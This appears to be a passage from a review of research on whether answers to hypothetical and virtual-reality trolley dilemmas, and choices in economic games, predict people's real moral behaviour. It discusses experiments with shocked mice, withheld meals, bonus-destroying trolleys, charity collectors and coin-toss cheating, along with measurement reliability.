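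People can show the same preference in text and in virtual reality without holding it as a moral value. Sütfeld and colleagues found weak evidence that people keener to make a good impression were more likely to sacrifice men instead of women, and another virtual reality experiment found a similar pattern. If the wish to look good affects choices equally in both formats, comparing them won't reveal its influence. Sütfeld's team has argued that designers should base ethical systems for cars on human decisions made in the same context. But a driver who spares a woman in a split second might reject a rule that gives women's lives more weight in every car.

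Some outcomes in a driving simulator reflect slow reactions rather than moral choices. Samuel and colleagues gave 32 drivers two seconds to react in poor visibility. When they had to hit either five pedestrians or one, only 43% hit the one. In another scene, drivers could avoid the five without hitting anyone, and only 62.5% did. If the same share of drivers could react in time in the first scene, then about 69% of those able to steer away from the five did so (43 ÷ 62.5). Without the second scene, a researcher could have mistaken the 43% for a rejection of the utilitarian option.

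### How close virtual choices are to real ones

Virtual dilemmas affect people physically. In Francis and colleagues' first experiment, heart rate rose during the virtual footbridge dilemma but fell when participants pushed an ordinary virtual object, so the headset alone did not cause the rise. But a faster heart rate doesn't show that participants believed they were hurting a real person. McDonald and colleagues describe an experiment by Cushman and others in which people pretended to stab an experimenter with a rubber knife or shoot him with a replica gun. Their bodies reacted more strongly than when they watched someone else do the same, although they knew nobody would be hurt.

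A choice made in a headset is still hypothetical. Participants might hesitate much longer on a real bridge, where they could go to prison, lose their friends or have to live with having killed someone. Earlier research found that people make more deontological choices when real humans watch them. According to its title, *You can't judge me!* (2024) found no such influence from virtual observers in an experiment with 62 people. This suggests that a virtual crowd would not recreate the social pressure of a real one.

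The philosopher Erick Ramirez has criticized the realism of several of these experiments. Pucci and Gagliardi summarize his complaints:

- Participants arrived in the scene without any explanation of why they were there.
- In Patil and colleagues' version, they looked down on the tracks like gods and met eight scenes in quick succession, much as in a video game.
- In Francis and colleagues' version, a voice from nowhere suggested pushing the man, so the idea did not come from the participant.

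Better design could fix some of this, but it would raise an ethical problem. Ramirez and La Barge argue that if it would be wrong to put someone through an experience in reality, it is also wrong to put them through it in a simulation that feels real. A virtual footbridge dilemma therefore becomes harder to justify as it becomes more convincing.

If virtual choices revealed something stable about people, they should also match personality measures. In Francis and colleagues' first experiment, participants who scored lower on honesty and humility were more likely to push the man, but the second experiment did not confirm this. In Francis and colleagues' experiment with the robotic arm, psychopathic traits predicted how hard students pushed, but not how often. The samples were small, so the experiments could have missed a modest link.

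Pucci and Gagliardi's review describes no experiment that followed the same people from a virtual dilemma to a choice with real consequences. Terbeck and colleagues asked their participants whether they would make the same decision in real life, but their answers are only further predictions. Patil and colleagues write that predicting real-life behavior was not their main aim, and Francis and colleagues say something similar. Other researchers have compared hypothetical answers with choices that had real effects, including electric shocks to mice and to people, but they presented the dilemmas in writing instead of through headsets.

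## Whether hypothetical dilemmas predict choices with real consequences

Answers to written dilemmas can fail to predict real behavior in two ways. People may, on average, choose differently when the consequences are real. Or, even if the averages match, those who favor an option on paper may be no more likely than anyone else to take it in practice.

Suppose that 60 of 100 people say they would press a button that harms one person to spare several, and all 100 later face the choice for real. Their behavior could follow any of these patterns:

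| Pattern | Press, of the 60 who said yes | Press, of the 40 who said no | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average shifts, answers informative | 60 | 20 | 80 |
| Average shifts, answers uninformative | 48 | 32 | 80 |
| Average stays, answers informative | 60 | 0 | 60 |
| Average stays, answers uninformative | 36 | 24 | 60 |

Suppose 60 of 100 people say they would press a button to spare a prisoner, and 40 say they wouldn't. If all 60 press it when the choice is real, along with 20 of the other 40, the answers underestimate the total by 20 people but still reveal a lot about individuals. If 36 of the 60 and 24 of the 40 press it, the answers predict the total perfectly, but 60% of each group pressed, so a person's answer doesn't help predict their choice. An accurate total is enough for a researcher who wants to know how many people would spare a prisoner, but finding out what Alex values requires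 answers that distinguish her from other people.

### Meals for children in Uganda

In 2014, Natalie Gold, Andrew Colman and Briony Pulford gave the trolley problem real consequences by putting meals at stake instead of lives (Colman, Gold and Pulford, 2019, *Comparing Hypothetical and Real-Life Trolley Problems*). Five children in a Ugandan orphanage were about to lose a meal already allocated to them, and participants could click a switch so that one other child lost a meal instead.

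Real consequences made participants less likely to click the switch, which was the utilitarian choice. In a hypothetical version, 91% of British participants predicted that they would click it, but only 80% did when the meals were real. Among Chinese participants, the figures were 73% and 49%.

On the log-odds scale used earlier, the fall was about 0.9 for the British participants and 1.0 for the Chinese, although in percentages it looks more than twice as large among the Chinese. The British were more willing to click in both versions, so the hypothetical answers correctly predicted which group would be more willing but overestimated the willingness of both. These percentages can't show whether hypothetical answers also predict which individuals within each group are more willing.

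In 2015, the same researchers asked participants what they thought of the real decision as well as what they would do. Some could save the five meals by clicking a switch in an on-screen animation. Others faced a version of the footbridge dilemma, in which they had to drag a photo of the single child into the path of the threat. As in earlier research, more people judged the act permissible with the switch than with the photo. But Colman and colleagues found no significant difference in how many people did it, though they caution that this does not prove the rates were equal.

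People's judgments of what was permissible thus differed from what they did, but their views on whether the act was right were still related to their choices. This fits the pattern in which the average response shifts but individual answers still help predict behavior. It is a fairly easy test, though, because participants were judging the same decision they faced. Predicting that decision from other dilemmas answered weeks earlier would be harder.

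The harm in the meal experiments was also unusual. Bostyn and Roets (2019) point out in *Should Trolleys Be Scared of Mice?* that the orphanage would not have received these meals without the experiment, so the children as a group gained no matter what participants chose. The effects came weeks later and on another continent. A participant who clicked the switch was withholding a gift from a child she would never meet, which may feel very different from hurting someone in the same room.

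### Shocking one mouse to spare five

In *Of Mice, Men, and Trolleys*, Bostyn, Sevenhant and Roets (2018) wanted participants to see the victims. They chose mice because human victims would have to consent, and the trolley problem requires unwilling victims.

In the experiment, 208 students at Ghent University in Belgium first read ten trolley-style dilemmas online and rated how appropriate the utilitarian option was, from 1 to 5. They also filled in questionnaires about traits such as empathy, psychopathy and enjoyment of difficult thinking. One to two weeks later, 192 of them came to the laboratory one at a time and made the real choice.

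Each student saw an electroshock machine connected to two cages, one with five mice and one with a single mouse. The experimenter explained that the machine would give the five mice a very painful but nonlethal shock in 20 seconds, unless the student pressed a button to send the shock to the single mouse. The experimenter had also told students that the study was not about obedience and that they could leave at any time with full course credit. When the timer ran out, nothing happened to the mice.

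Another 83 students rated the same ten dilemmas, read a description of the mouse experiment and said whether they would press the button. Of these, 66% said yes, while 84% of the students who faced the real choice pressed it, a statistically significant difference (p = 0.017).

The results for individual students were weaker. Among students who only imagined the mice, each additional point in their average rating of the ten dilemmas multiplied the odds of pressing by 2.14 (p = 0.03). Among students in front of the cages, each point multiplied the odds by 1.35, which could easily be due to chance (p = 0.41). In the imagined version, a student whose rating was one point above average would have had roughly an 81% chance of pressing, compared with 66% for a student with an average rating. In the real version, the chances would have been roughly 88% and 84%.

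None of the personality questionnaires significantly predicted the real choice either. Students with more psychopathic traits had rated the utilitarian option higher in the written dilemmas (r = 0.24), as in the research by Kahane and others described earlier, but they were not significantly more likely to press the button. Bostyn and colleagues concluded that students who pressed it acted from genuine concern for the greater good, not from a lack of empathy. That conclusion goes further than their evidence, because even if callousness played no part, a student might press because the button was there or because doing nothing for 20 seconds felt worse.

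The ratings did predict how students experienced the choice. Among those who pressed the button, each additional rating point was associated with pressing about 1.4 seconds sooner. Students also reported 0.6 points less doubt and 0.7 points less discomfort, on a seven-point scale, for each additional rating point. Two people may therefore press the same button for different reasons or with very different feelings, and the written dilemmas seem to have captured some of that difference.

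It is less clear whether the students believed the shocks were real. When asked afterward how certain they had been that the mice would not be shocked, they gave an average answer of 55%, and only 12 said they had been completely certain. Most also reported strong discomfort, with an average rating of 5.3 out of 7, and leaving out the most skeptical students did not change the results. But Colman and colleagues doubt that discomfort proves belief, since many students know about Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments, in which the electric shocks were fake. Some students may also have exaggerated their doubts once they learned that the shocks were not real. Many of them probably thought their choice might have real consequences, which places it somewhere between a hypothetical choice and a fully consequential one.

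### Did real consequences weaken the link?

In 2019, *Psychological Science* published four commentaries on the mouse experiment, along with Bostyn and Roets's reply. In one, Evans and Brandt argued that the researchers' conclusion required a test of whether the link differed between the two groups, called an interaction test, which they had not done. A significant link in one group and a nonsignificant link in the other do not show that the two links differ.

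Evans and Brandt tested whether the ratings' effect differed between imagined and real choices, and found no significant interaction. The published effects, on the log-odds scale, were 0.76 for imagined choices and 0.30 for real ones. The difference of 0.46 has a standard error of roughly 0.50, so chance alone would often produce a gap that large.

Bostyn and Roets accept that the comparison between the two groups is inconclusive. They note that the experiment had less than a 50% chance of producing a significant result if a medium-sized interaction existed. Evans and Brandt calculated a Bayes factor, which measures how well the data fit one hypothesis compared with another, and their result favored no interaction. Bostyn and Roets's own Bayes factor favored a weaker link with real choices, but they say neither result is strong enough to settle the matter.

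They still defend their conclusion that the ratings barely predicted the real choice. They calculate that the experiment had 80% power to detect an odds ratio of 1.74 and at least 97% power to detect one of 2.14, the value for imagined choices. But the published result looks less precise. An odds ratio of 1.35 with a test statistic of z = 0.83 implies a 95% confidence interval from about 0.66 to 2.7, so the true link could be zero or as strong as the link with imagined choices. With that much uncertainty, the experiment would detect an odds ratio of 2.14 only about 56% of the time. The two power figures may differ because the original calculation put the ratings on a different scale.

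Precision is low partly because few students refused. If 84% of 192 students pressed the button, only about 31 did not, and the analysis depends on how those 31 differed from the rest.

Bostyn and colleagues also reported a Bayes factor of 5.61 in favor of no link between the ratings and the real choice. That figure depends on how strong one expects a link to be if it exists. Their calculation gave about 70% of the weight to very strong links, in which one rating point would multiply or divide the odds of pressing by more than 2.7. The result is therefore good evidence against a strong link but much weaker evidence against a weak one.

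### Judging an act and doing it

Colman and colleagues raised a different objection, that the question changed along with the setting, as it had in many of the virtual reality experiments. Students rated whether an act was appropriate in the ten dilemmas, but the mouse experiment recorded whether they pressed the button. Nobody asked the students in front of the cages whether pressing it was appropriate, so the weak link between ratings and choices does not necessarily mean that they judged real and imagined cases differently.

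The hypothetical group provides a partial answer. Those students also rated how appropriate acts were and then said what they would do, and their ratings predicted their answers. To separate judging from acting, researchers would still need both judgments and choices from people facing the mice and from people imagining them. An earlier experiment by Gold and colleagues suggests that judgments can also change when the consequences are real. The victims in that experiment were quiz participants who could lose their winnings, and people judged the real case differently from the hypothetical one.

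The students had also rated how appropriate the deontological option was, so Plunkett and Greene proposed subtracting one rating from the other. The resulting score had a marginally significant link with the real choice. Bostyn and Roets object that subtraction loses information, since a student who finds both options fully appropriate gets the same score as one who finds both completely wrong. They also warn against relying on marginal results.

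Plunkett and Greene argue that trolley dilemmas are meant to reveal how people think, for example through their reactions to the switch and footbridge cases, and not necessarily how one person differs from another. In a third commentary, Białek, Turpin and Fugelsang defend hypothetical dilemmas because these can show how people judge others, which most people do far more often than they face such a choice themselves.

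Both defenses are reasonable for psychologists who study moral judgment in general. They don't help anyone infer a particular player's values from her answers, because that inference depends on differences between people.

Bostyn and a larger team published a replication of the mouse experiment in *Collabra: Psychology* in 2025. In *Consequential Ethical Dilemmas*, Dickinson (2026) describes the results of the mouse research as mixed and open to criticism, citing the replication and Plunkett and Greene's commentary.

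### Why the averages moved in opposite directions

Real consequences made the utilitarian choice more common in the mouse experiment and less common in the meal experiment. The changes were similar in size, at about 1.0 on the log-odds scale for mice and 0.9 to 1.0 for meals. Adjusting hypothetical answers about meals by the change found with mice would therefore make them less accurate predictions of real choices.

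A higher rate of utilitarian choices in virtual reality doesn't by itself show that those choices are closer to real ones. Bostyn and colleagues noted that people also made more utilitarian choices in front of real mice, which could support that interpretation, but the meal experiment points the other way.

Colman and colleagues suggest that students may have mispredicted their own feelings. The economist George Loewenstein describes a "hot-cold empathy gap", in which calm people underestimate how much strong feelings will change what they want. People also tend to overestimate how bad an unpleasant feeling will be. A student answering a hypothetical question might expect to feel too awful to shock a mouse, then find that she can do it when the choice is real.

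A similar misprediction may explain an experiment by FeldmanHall and colleagues, in which people said they would give up more money to spare others from mild electric shocks than they did when the money and shocks were real. Self-interest may also have contributed, because people kept more money when the choice was real. It cannot explain the result of the mouse experiment in the same way, because participants there gained nothing by pressing the button.

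The empathy gap does not obviously explain why people were less willing to take a meal from one child to save five. Bostyn and Roets think the kind of harm may matter, because people react differently to losing a benefit than to suffering an injury. Colman and colleagues point to the difference between mice and people, and to evidence that people distribute pain differently from money. The two experiments differ in all these ways and in how close the victims were, so comparing them cannot show which difference was responsible.

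Bostyn and colleagues also suggest that people may use hypothetical answers to look good. Refusing to hurt anyone might seem more admirable, which would explain why fewer people said they would shock the mouse than actually did. But the experimenter stayed in the room during the real choice, while the ratings came from an online questionnaire, so students trying to impress someone had at least as much reason to do so in the laboratory.

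*Untested Assumptions and Tenuous Evidence*, which criticizes the theory that separate mental processes produce utilitarian and deontological choices, offers a simpler explanation of the mouse result. It argues that people may weigh the options in the same way but need less reason to act, without switching to another kind of moral reasoning. Decision researchers call this a response bias. In the formula from the first section, it would add the same amount to everyone's log-odds.

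A response bias could explain an average shift in either direction, but it would leave individuals in the same order, so students who rated the utilitarian option higher would still be the most likely to press the button. If the ratings do not predict the real choice, something besides response bias must also differ between the hypothetical and real choices. The mouse experiment had only about 31 refusals, too few to show whether this is the case.

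### When the victims are people

Bostyn and his colleagues later ran the experiment with people as the victims. *Beyond Hypothetical Trolleys* (2025) reports two studies, with 794 participants in total, that used real electric shocks. Two people working with the researchers would receive a painful shock unless the participant redirected it to a third.

Dries Bostyn explains the procedure in an essay for the magazine Psyche, *What a real-life 'trolley problem' reveals about morality*. Participants first answered a series of written dilemmas, including a trolley case and one about bombing a terrorist hideout near a kindergarten. Two weeks later, they came to the laboratory and saw three people with electrodes on their wrists. To spare two of them a shock by redirecting it to the third, participants had to go over to the third person, make eye contact and push a button attached to that person's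 shoulder.

Using people instead of mice removes the doubt about whether the victims matter as much as humans, but it brings back the problem of consent that had led the researchers to use mice. The three people had agreed to take part, and the shocks were safe. A participant might be willing to hurt one volunteer to spare two others but refuse to hurt someone who had not agreed.

The researchers varied how close participants were to the people who might receive the shock, and whether those people were men or women. Neither made a significant difference to what participants chose. Bostyn and Roets had suggested that distance might help explain the meal experiment's different results. But varying distance by a few steps within a laboratory is a poor test of whether the distance between Europe and Uganda matters.

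This time the written answers did predict behavior, though the researchers describe the strength of the link differently. *Beyond Hypothetical Trolleys* states in its abstract that the answers "moderately predict" real choices, while Bostyn calls the connection "only very modest" in his essay. Both descriptions could fit the same result, because psychologists conventionally call a correlation of 0.3 medium-sized, but in Rosenthal's display it means a split of only 65% to 35%. With 794 people, the researchers could also have detected a correlation as small as 0.1, or a split of 55% to 45%.

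### Choosing a second time

Participants made their choice, watched the shocks, and then faced the same decision again. About a third changed their minds, mostly to share the pain more evenly. Bostyn writes that participants' first choice did not predict their second.

Two-thirds of participants repeated their choice, but that much repetition can occur by chance when one option is much more popular. Suppose that 79% of people choose to shock the single person each time and that the two choices are unrelated. About 62% would shock that person both times and 4% would do so neither time, so about two-thirds would still make the same choice twice. If participants were evenly split, the same rate of repetition would mean a correlation of about 0.33 between the two choices. To tell whether repeated choices in a game show a stable preference, researchers therefore need to compare the rate of repetition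 with the rate expected by chance.

Participants who changed their choice in the second round may still have been consistent. Someone who had just seen the single person in pain might think it was the pair's turn. Bostyn quotes a participant who deliberately did the opposite the second time. This participant may have made one utilitarian and one deontological choice by following a single principle, that nobody should bear all the pain. A researcher who treated the two rounds as identical would conclude that this person had no stable values, or would average the choices and place the participant halfway between utilitarianism and deontology.

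Other reasons don't fit the usual labels either. Some participants thought the pair would suffer less because they had each other, so they left the shock where it was. Others did not want to be responsible for choosing the victim and preferred to leave it to fate. Both groups made what researchers call the deontological choice, but the first may have been trying to minimize suffering, as a utilitarian would.

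A single real choice can also establish only so much, because it depends on circumstances that researchers may not have measured. This matters because they often treat behavior with real consequences as the standard for judging hypothetical answers. *Beyond Trolleyology* calls the evidence that dilemma answers predict real moral behavior "rather mixed" and notes that many studies measured the answers, the behavior or both only once, which leaves a lot of room for error.

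The formula for imprecise measurement given earlier shows how much this could matter. The mouse experiment's ten ratings of the utilitarian option were fairly consistent with each other (reliability 0.86). If the single button press had a reliability of 0.3 as a measure of how a student tends to act, a true correlation of 0.4 would appear as only about 0.2. The weak correlations in these experiments may therefore understate how well written answers predict what people do over many occasions. Correcting for this doesn't make one particular act easier to predict, because that act also depends on the chance circumstances of the occasion.

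### Bonuses on the tracks

David Dickinson, an economist at Appalachian State University, collected more choices from each person by using money. In his Payoff-Trolley game, the trolley runs over bags that each represent another participant's $1 bonus. Players can do nothing and let the trolley destroy any bags on the main track, or pull a lever to send it onto a sidetrack.

Each of the 15 scenarios had zero, one, three or five bags on each track. In some, such as five bags against one, the player had to sacrifice one person's bonus to save more. In others, one track was empty, so the player could save every bonus. After everyone had chosen, the researcher put participants into random groups and applied one person's choice in one scenario. That person kept her own bonus whatever happened, so she had no financial reason to prefer either option.

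All 301 players had answered hypothetical life-and-death trolley dilemmas for Dickinson four to five years earlier. He could therefore compare the same people's hypothetical and consequential choices after enough time for them to forget most of their earlier answers. He checked whether people who had fallen into a category in the earlier dilemmas were more likely to fall into it again, after accounting for age, sex, sleepiness, concern for others and a test of reasoning:

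| What the player did | Increase in probability if she had done the same before | One-tailed p |
|---|---|---|
| Always destroyed the fewest bonuses | 13 points | 0.003 |
| Always did so when both tracks had bags | 7 points | 0.058 |
| At least once, failed to pull the lever when this would have saved bonuses | 18 points | 0.035 |
| At least once, pulled it although this saved nothing or destroyed more | 13 points | 0.072 |
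| At least once, pulled it although this destroyed more | 5 points | Not significant |

Dickinson had predicted the direction of the links in advance and so used one-tailed tests, which make it easier to reach significance. By the usual two-tailed standard, only the link for always destroying the fewest bonuses is clearly significant.

Notably, answers about deaths predicted choices about dollars even across a gap of four to five years. But the strongest link may not reflect views about sacrifice. Players counted as always destroying the fewest bonuses only if they also got the easy scenarios right, such as pulling the lever when the sidetrack was empty. Someone who clicked carelessly in both studies would fail both times, whatever her moral views. When Dickinson considered only the scenarios with bags on both tracks, where saving more bonuses meant sacrificing someone else's, the link fell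 to 7 points.

The reasoning test supports this suspicion but does not confirm it. The test has six questions, and people who do well on such tests tend to check their first answer before accepting it. With each additional correct answer, a player was about 3 points more likely to destroy the fewest bonuses every time, and less likely to pull the lever when it did no good. Dickinson suggests that this habit may help connect hypothetical and real choices. The 13-point link remained after he accounted for test scores, so differences in reasoning on this test cannot explain all of it. The scores may not capture differences in how much attention people paid.

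Personality explained little of what players chose. Players with more "dark" traits, such as psychopathy and sadism, were slightly less likely to let the trolley destroy bonuses they could have saved. Dickinson had expected these traits to predict more harmful choices, as they had in the hypothetical dilemmas. As in the mouse experiment, the link between traits and hypothetical answers did not carry over to choices with real consequences.

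The 18-point link also depends on very few people. The percentages Dickinson reports imply that only 14 of the 301 players ever failed to pull the lever when it would have saved bonuses, so a few different choices could have changed the estimate a lot. Another 261 players (87%) destroyed the fewest bonuses in every scenario with bags on both tracks, so having six such scenarios instead of one did little to distinguish them from each other.

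The stakes were also low. In the scenario with five bags against one, a player's choice had only about a 1% chance of affecting anyone, because the researcher used one of 15 scenarios and one decision-maker per group. The most a victim could lose was a dollar, though a picture mistakenly labeled the bags as $5 and may have caused a misunderstanding. The game was therefore more consequential than a written dilemma but far less consequential than the mouse-cage experiment. As in the meal experiments, the harm was the loss of a benefit that the researcher had created.

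If players had to pay to save someone else's bonus, they would probably split more evenly between the options. Their choices would also show how much they were willing to give up for a stranger, which the experiment could not measure because the decision-maker was guaranteed a dollar.

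## Whether conduct in games predicts conduct outside them

Players in a game act, whereas people answering a dilemma only say what they would do. Economists have tested whether behavior in games carries over to other settings, mostly with simple games played for real money. These include the dictator game, in which one player divides money and the other has no say, and the public goods game, in which players contribute to a common pot. In the trust game, one player sends some of her money to another, the researcher triples it, and the recipient decides how much to send back.

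Economists usually interpret giving in the dictator game as altruism, returning money in the trust game as reciprocity, and contributing to the shared pot in the public goods game as cooperation. These games have no story and no character to play. As in Dickinson's Payoff-Trolley game, the choices have real consequences, because they change how much money another person receives. If behavior in any game predicts how people treat each other elsewhere, one might expect behavior in these games to do so.

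### Sharing money and helping strangers

*On the external validity of social preference games* (Galizzi and Navarro-Martínez, 2019) compared how people played several of these games with how the same people behaved outside the laboratory. An earlier version of the paper (2015) describes the experiment in detail. The researchers recruited 363 people, mostly current and former students in London, for three sessions in one week. In the first, participants reported how often they had done 20 kinds of helpful acts, such as giving money to a stranger. In the second, they played seven games, including the three above. In the third, they did an unrelated task about consumer products, collected £30 in notes and coins, and left one at a time.

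Outside the laboratory, a research assistant approached each participant with one of five requests. Of those asked to help carry two boxes to the basement, 88% agreed, and 70% of those asked to lend their phone did so. The other three requests were for donations. A children's charity received money from 58% of those asked to support it, the laboratory's own research from 50%, and an environmental charity from 33%.

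The researchers calculated 48 correlations between game decisions and responses to these requests. Only one was statistically significant, fewer than the two or three expected by chance. It was between the amount people sent in the trust game and their donations to the children's charity (r = 0.54). The researchers think this was a coincidence, since the dictator game resembles a donation more closely and showed no such link. Game decisions were also only weakly correlated with the helpful acts that participants reported from their past, with no correlation above 0.2.

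But participants were fairly consistent from one game to another. Most correlations between game decisions were significant, and six were above 0.4. The games therefore seem to have measured something about the players, at least on that day, but whatever they measured did not visibly affect what the players did as they left.

The experiment could easily have missed weak links, because only 44 to 73 people faced each request. With 50 people, a correlation has to reach about 0.28 to be significant, and a true correlation of 0.14 would go undetected about five times in six. Wang and Navarro-Martinez (2023), in *Bridging the gap between the economics lab and the field*, report that 0.14 was the average correlation in the 2019 paper's review of earlier research, in which 39.7% of the correlations were significant. In Rosenthal's display, an r of 0.14 is a split of 57% to 43%. The true average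 may be lower, since researchers are less likely to publish a comparison that found nothing.

Some comparisons have been more encouraging. Benz and Meier found that people gave more generously in the laboratory than in a real decision about charity, but that giving in the two settings was correlated. Such results are hard to judge because economists have rarely stated in advance what their games should predict. In *Searching for the external validity of social preference games*, Navarro-Martinez and Pirla (2025) point out that defenders of a game can say it was never meant to predict a behavior if it fails to, and can find an analogy afterward if it succeeds. Researchers have compared these games with behavior as varied as fishing for shrimp, drinking beer and registering library books. Navarro-Martinez and Pirla therefore collected the settings that specialists expect the games to apply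 to, which include household life, politics, charity and work. They consider the games' validity largely unresolved.

### Making the game more like the act

In *Bridging the gap*, Wang and Navarro-Martinez chose one behavior in advance and changed the dictator game step by step to resemble it. The behavior was giving to a charity collector on a university square in Spain. Participants encountered her a few days after playing, just after the researchers had paid them €15 in cash. About 100 people played each version of the game, and the same group played the first two:

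| What participants did in the laboratory | Correlation with their donation on the square |
|---|---|
| Divided €5 from the researchers with another participant | 0.21 |
| Divided €5 from the researchers with a charity | 0.18 |
| Earned €5 by typing, then decided how much to give to the charity | 0.58 |
| Earned €4.90 by typing, then met a collector for the charity at the door | 0.65 |

Making participants earn the money made by far the biggest difference. When the money came from the researchers, even those who later gave nothing on the square had given the charity an average of €1.96. Generosity with a windfall apparently does little to predict generosity with one's own money. The same may be true of video games. A player who gives a beggar gold she just found in a chest may not give him gold she spent all evening earning.

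In the last version, a collector with a bucket asked for a donation in the same words participants would hear on the square. A correlation of 0.65 corresponds to a split of about 82% to 18%, but by then the game was almost the same as the behavior it was supposed to predict. Some people may also have given on the square because they remembered giving at the laboratory door and wanted to be consistent. Playing did not change the average donation, since groups who had not played gave about as much on the square, but it could still have made individual participants more consistent.

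A few weeks later, participants received an email with a link to volunteering opportunities. The changes that made the game much better at predicting donations did not help it predict who would look at these opportunities. A game can therefore be an excellent test of whether someone will put coins in a bucket but a poor test of whether she is generous, which is what someone who wants to learn about values from games needs to know.

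### Cheating when nobody can check

Tests of cheating give somewhat more consistent results. Cohn and Maréchal (2015), in *Laboratory Measure of Cheating Predicts School Misconduct*, gave 162 Swiss students aged 12 to 20 an envelope with ten coins, each worth half a franc. The students were allowed to keep every coin that landed heads, but they tossed the coins behind a partition, so they could take all ten without being caught. On average, they took 62.8% of the coins, which implies that they pocketed about a quarter of those that landed tails.

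Their teachers, who were not in the room, rated how often each student disrupted class, missed homework and was absent. Students who had taken all ten coins scored 0.53 standard deviations higher for misbehavior than students who had taken five, after adjusting for age, sex, nationality, school, parents' education and cognitive ability. These background measures alone explained 30.3% of the variation in misbehavior, and adding the coins raised this to 33.3%. The gain is small but meets the harder standard set out earlier, that a game should forecast conduct better than simpler information does. The game forecasts rule-breaking in general rather than lying in particular, since a student who skips homework has not necessarily lied to anyone.

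For *Cheating in the Lab Predicts Fraud in the Field*, Dai, Galeotti and Villeval (2016) recruited 244 bus and tram passengers at a stop in Lyon, leaving out anyone with a monthly pass. They promised to exchange each passenger's used ticket for a new one, which revealed that 102 of them had no valid ticket. In the laboratory, the passengers rolled a die under a cup and reported which of three equally likely colors came up. One color paid nothing, another paid €3 and the best paid €5. If everyone were honest, about a third would report the best color. Among passengers with a ticket, 46% reported it, compared with 64% of those without one. This difference corresponds to a correlation of about 0.18.

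The passengers also decided whether to buy a €1.70 ticket for an imaginary bus with no inspectors. Those who had traveled without a real ticket skipped the imaginary fare 45% of the time, compared with 28% for the others.

The two tasks gave conflicting results for 33 passengers who had no ticket but said they never dodged fares. In the die task, 64% of them reported the best color, the same share as among ticketless passengers who admitted dodging fares. On the imaginary bus, they skipped the fare only 23% of the time, compared with 55% for those who admitted it. Dai and colleagues suggest that these passengers cared about their image. Nobody could check the die, but the computer recorded every bus decision. Video games also record choices, so telemetry may make such people look more honest than they are, at least if they are thinking about being recorded while they play.

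Another 35 participants came straight from the office where they had paid a fine for traveling without a ticket. Only 43% of them reported the best color, so they looked about as honest as passengers with a ticket, but they skipped 42% of the imaginary fares. The fine may have made them more honest for a while, or people who pay their fines may already be more honest than other fare dodgers.

*Who cheats?* (Keller and Kiss, 2024) lists other kinds of real-world dishonesty that correlate with cheating in such tasks, including deceptive market practices and fraudulent absence from work. For example, nurses in India who reported better die rolls also missed work more often. Agreement across such different groups is reassuring, although here too researchers may have published studies that found a correlation more readily than studies that didn't.

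### How a noisy choice limits prediction

In the coin experiment, the number of coins a student took depended partly on luck. An honest student will sometimes toss seven heads, and a student who lies about one coin may still take only four. If each student had a fixed chance of pocketing any given coin, the spread in the published results implies that luck accounts for about two-thirds of the differences in how many coins students took. The reliability of the ten tosses would then be about 0.34, compared with 0.72 for the teachers' ratings.

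By the formula given earlier for imprecise measurement, the observed correlation could not be expected to exceed √(0.34 × 0.72), or 0.49, even if students' tendency to cheat matched their misbehavior perfectly. Another standard formula gives the reliability of *k* similar choices when a single one has a reliability of *r*:

reliability of *k* choices = *kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)

Working backward from ten tosses, one toss has a reliability of only about 0.05. The published link between coins and misbehavior corresponds to a correlation of roughly 0.2, which suggests a true correlation of about 0.4. With other numbers of tosses, the results would look like this:

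| Tosses per student | Reliability | Highest correlation to expect | Expected if the true correlation is 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.19 | 0.08 |
| 10 | 0.34 | 0.49 | 0.20 |
| 100 | 0.84 | 0.78 | 0.31 |

With only one coin toss per student, a researcher would probably have found no correlation and might have concluded that cheating in a game is unrelated to behavior at school. One choice in a story may be more reliable than one coin toss, but it is still a single observation. Collecting more game data helps only up to a point, because the measure of real behavior is noisy too. Even with unlimited tosses, the expected correlation with these teachers' ratings could not exceed 0.85, and the limit would be much lower if real behavior were measured by a single act.

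*Increasing the external validity of social preference games by reducing measurement error* (Wang and Navarro-Martinez, 2023) tested whether averaging helps in practice. For 14 days, participants reconstructed what they had done each day, which let the researchers track their helpful acts. The participants also played three economic games on seven occasions. The games had a low correlation with any single helpful act, but predicted much better as the researchers combined more acts and more rounds of play. Correcting statistically for measurement error improved the prediction further. This suggests that the disappointing results of one-time comparisons, like the requests outside the London laboratory, come partly from noise.

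*Do multiple-trial games better reflect prosocial behavior than single-trial games?* reaches a similar conclusion about self-reported donations, commuting and environmental behavior. Averaging over many rounds was especially effective for the prisoner's dilemma but only somewhat for a public goods game. In both studies, people described their own conduct, so some of the agreement between games and reports could come from participants who wanted to look kind in both.

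Averaging over many choices also does not remove the effect of in-game rewards. If a player kills a hundred prisoners for points, the average would mostly measure how much that player likes points.

### A game that measures honesty

*Construct and Predictive Validity of an Assessment Game to Measure Honesty-Humility* (Barends, de Vries and van Vugt, 2021) tests a game designed to measure the moral trait of honesty-humility. This is one of six traits in a widely used model of personality, and people who score high on it tend to be sincere, fair and modest and to have little interest in wealth or status. In *Building docks*, van Vugt describes a game from the same group in which players develop a port company and face moral dilemmas. The researchers made it with a firm of business psychologists and recommend it for recruitment, so they have an interest in its success.

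In a first study with 116 people, scores in the assessment game matched players' descriptions of their own honesty and humility in a personality questionnaire, and were distinct from their other personality traits and cognitive ability. In a second study with 287 people, the game scores and self-descriptions together predicted who would cheat for financial gain better than the self-descriptions alone.

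The scores did not improve predictions of counterproductive behavior at work or of unethical behavior more generally. This is a problem for a recruitment tool, because employers care more about what people do at work than about how they behave in a test. Similarly, in the donation experiment, behavior in a game predicted the act the game resembled but not a different kind of generosity.

Job applicants who are assessed with a game have a reason to play an honest character. In *Construct validity of a personality assessment game in a simulated selection situation*, Barends and de Vries found no difference in honesty-humility scores between people in a simulated job selection and a control group. But the simulation had no real job at stake, and real applicants may try harder to look good.

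Tang, Xu and colleagues (2025) extended the approach to antisocial traits in *A Gamified Assessment Tool for Antisocial Personality Traits*. They designed a game to measure seven of these traits, including callousness and deceptiveness, because people tend to give flattering answers on questionnaires. To be useful as a measure of conduct, such a game has to do more than agree with those questionnaires, since it is meant to improve on them.

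### Toxic players at work

In commercial multiplayer games, players can mistreat real people. Riot Games' *League of Legends* puts strangers on teams for matches that last about half an hour. Scientific American's *Can a Video Game Company Tame Toxic Behavior?* explains that players depend on their teammates, talk to them in a chat window, and can report abusive players. Riot had a team read chat logs from thousands of games a day to find the source of this "toxicity".

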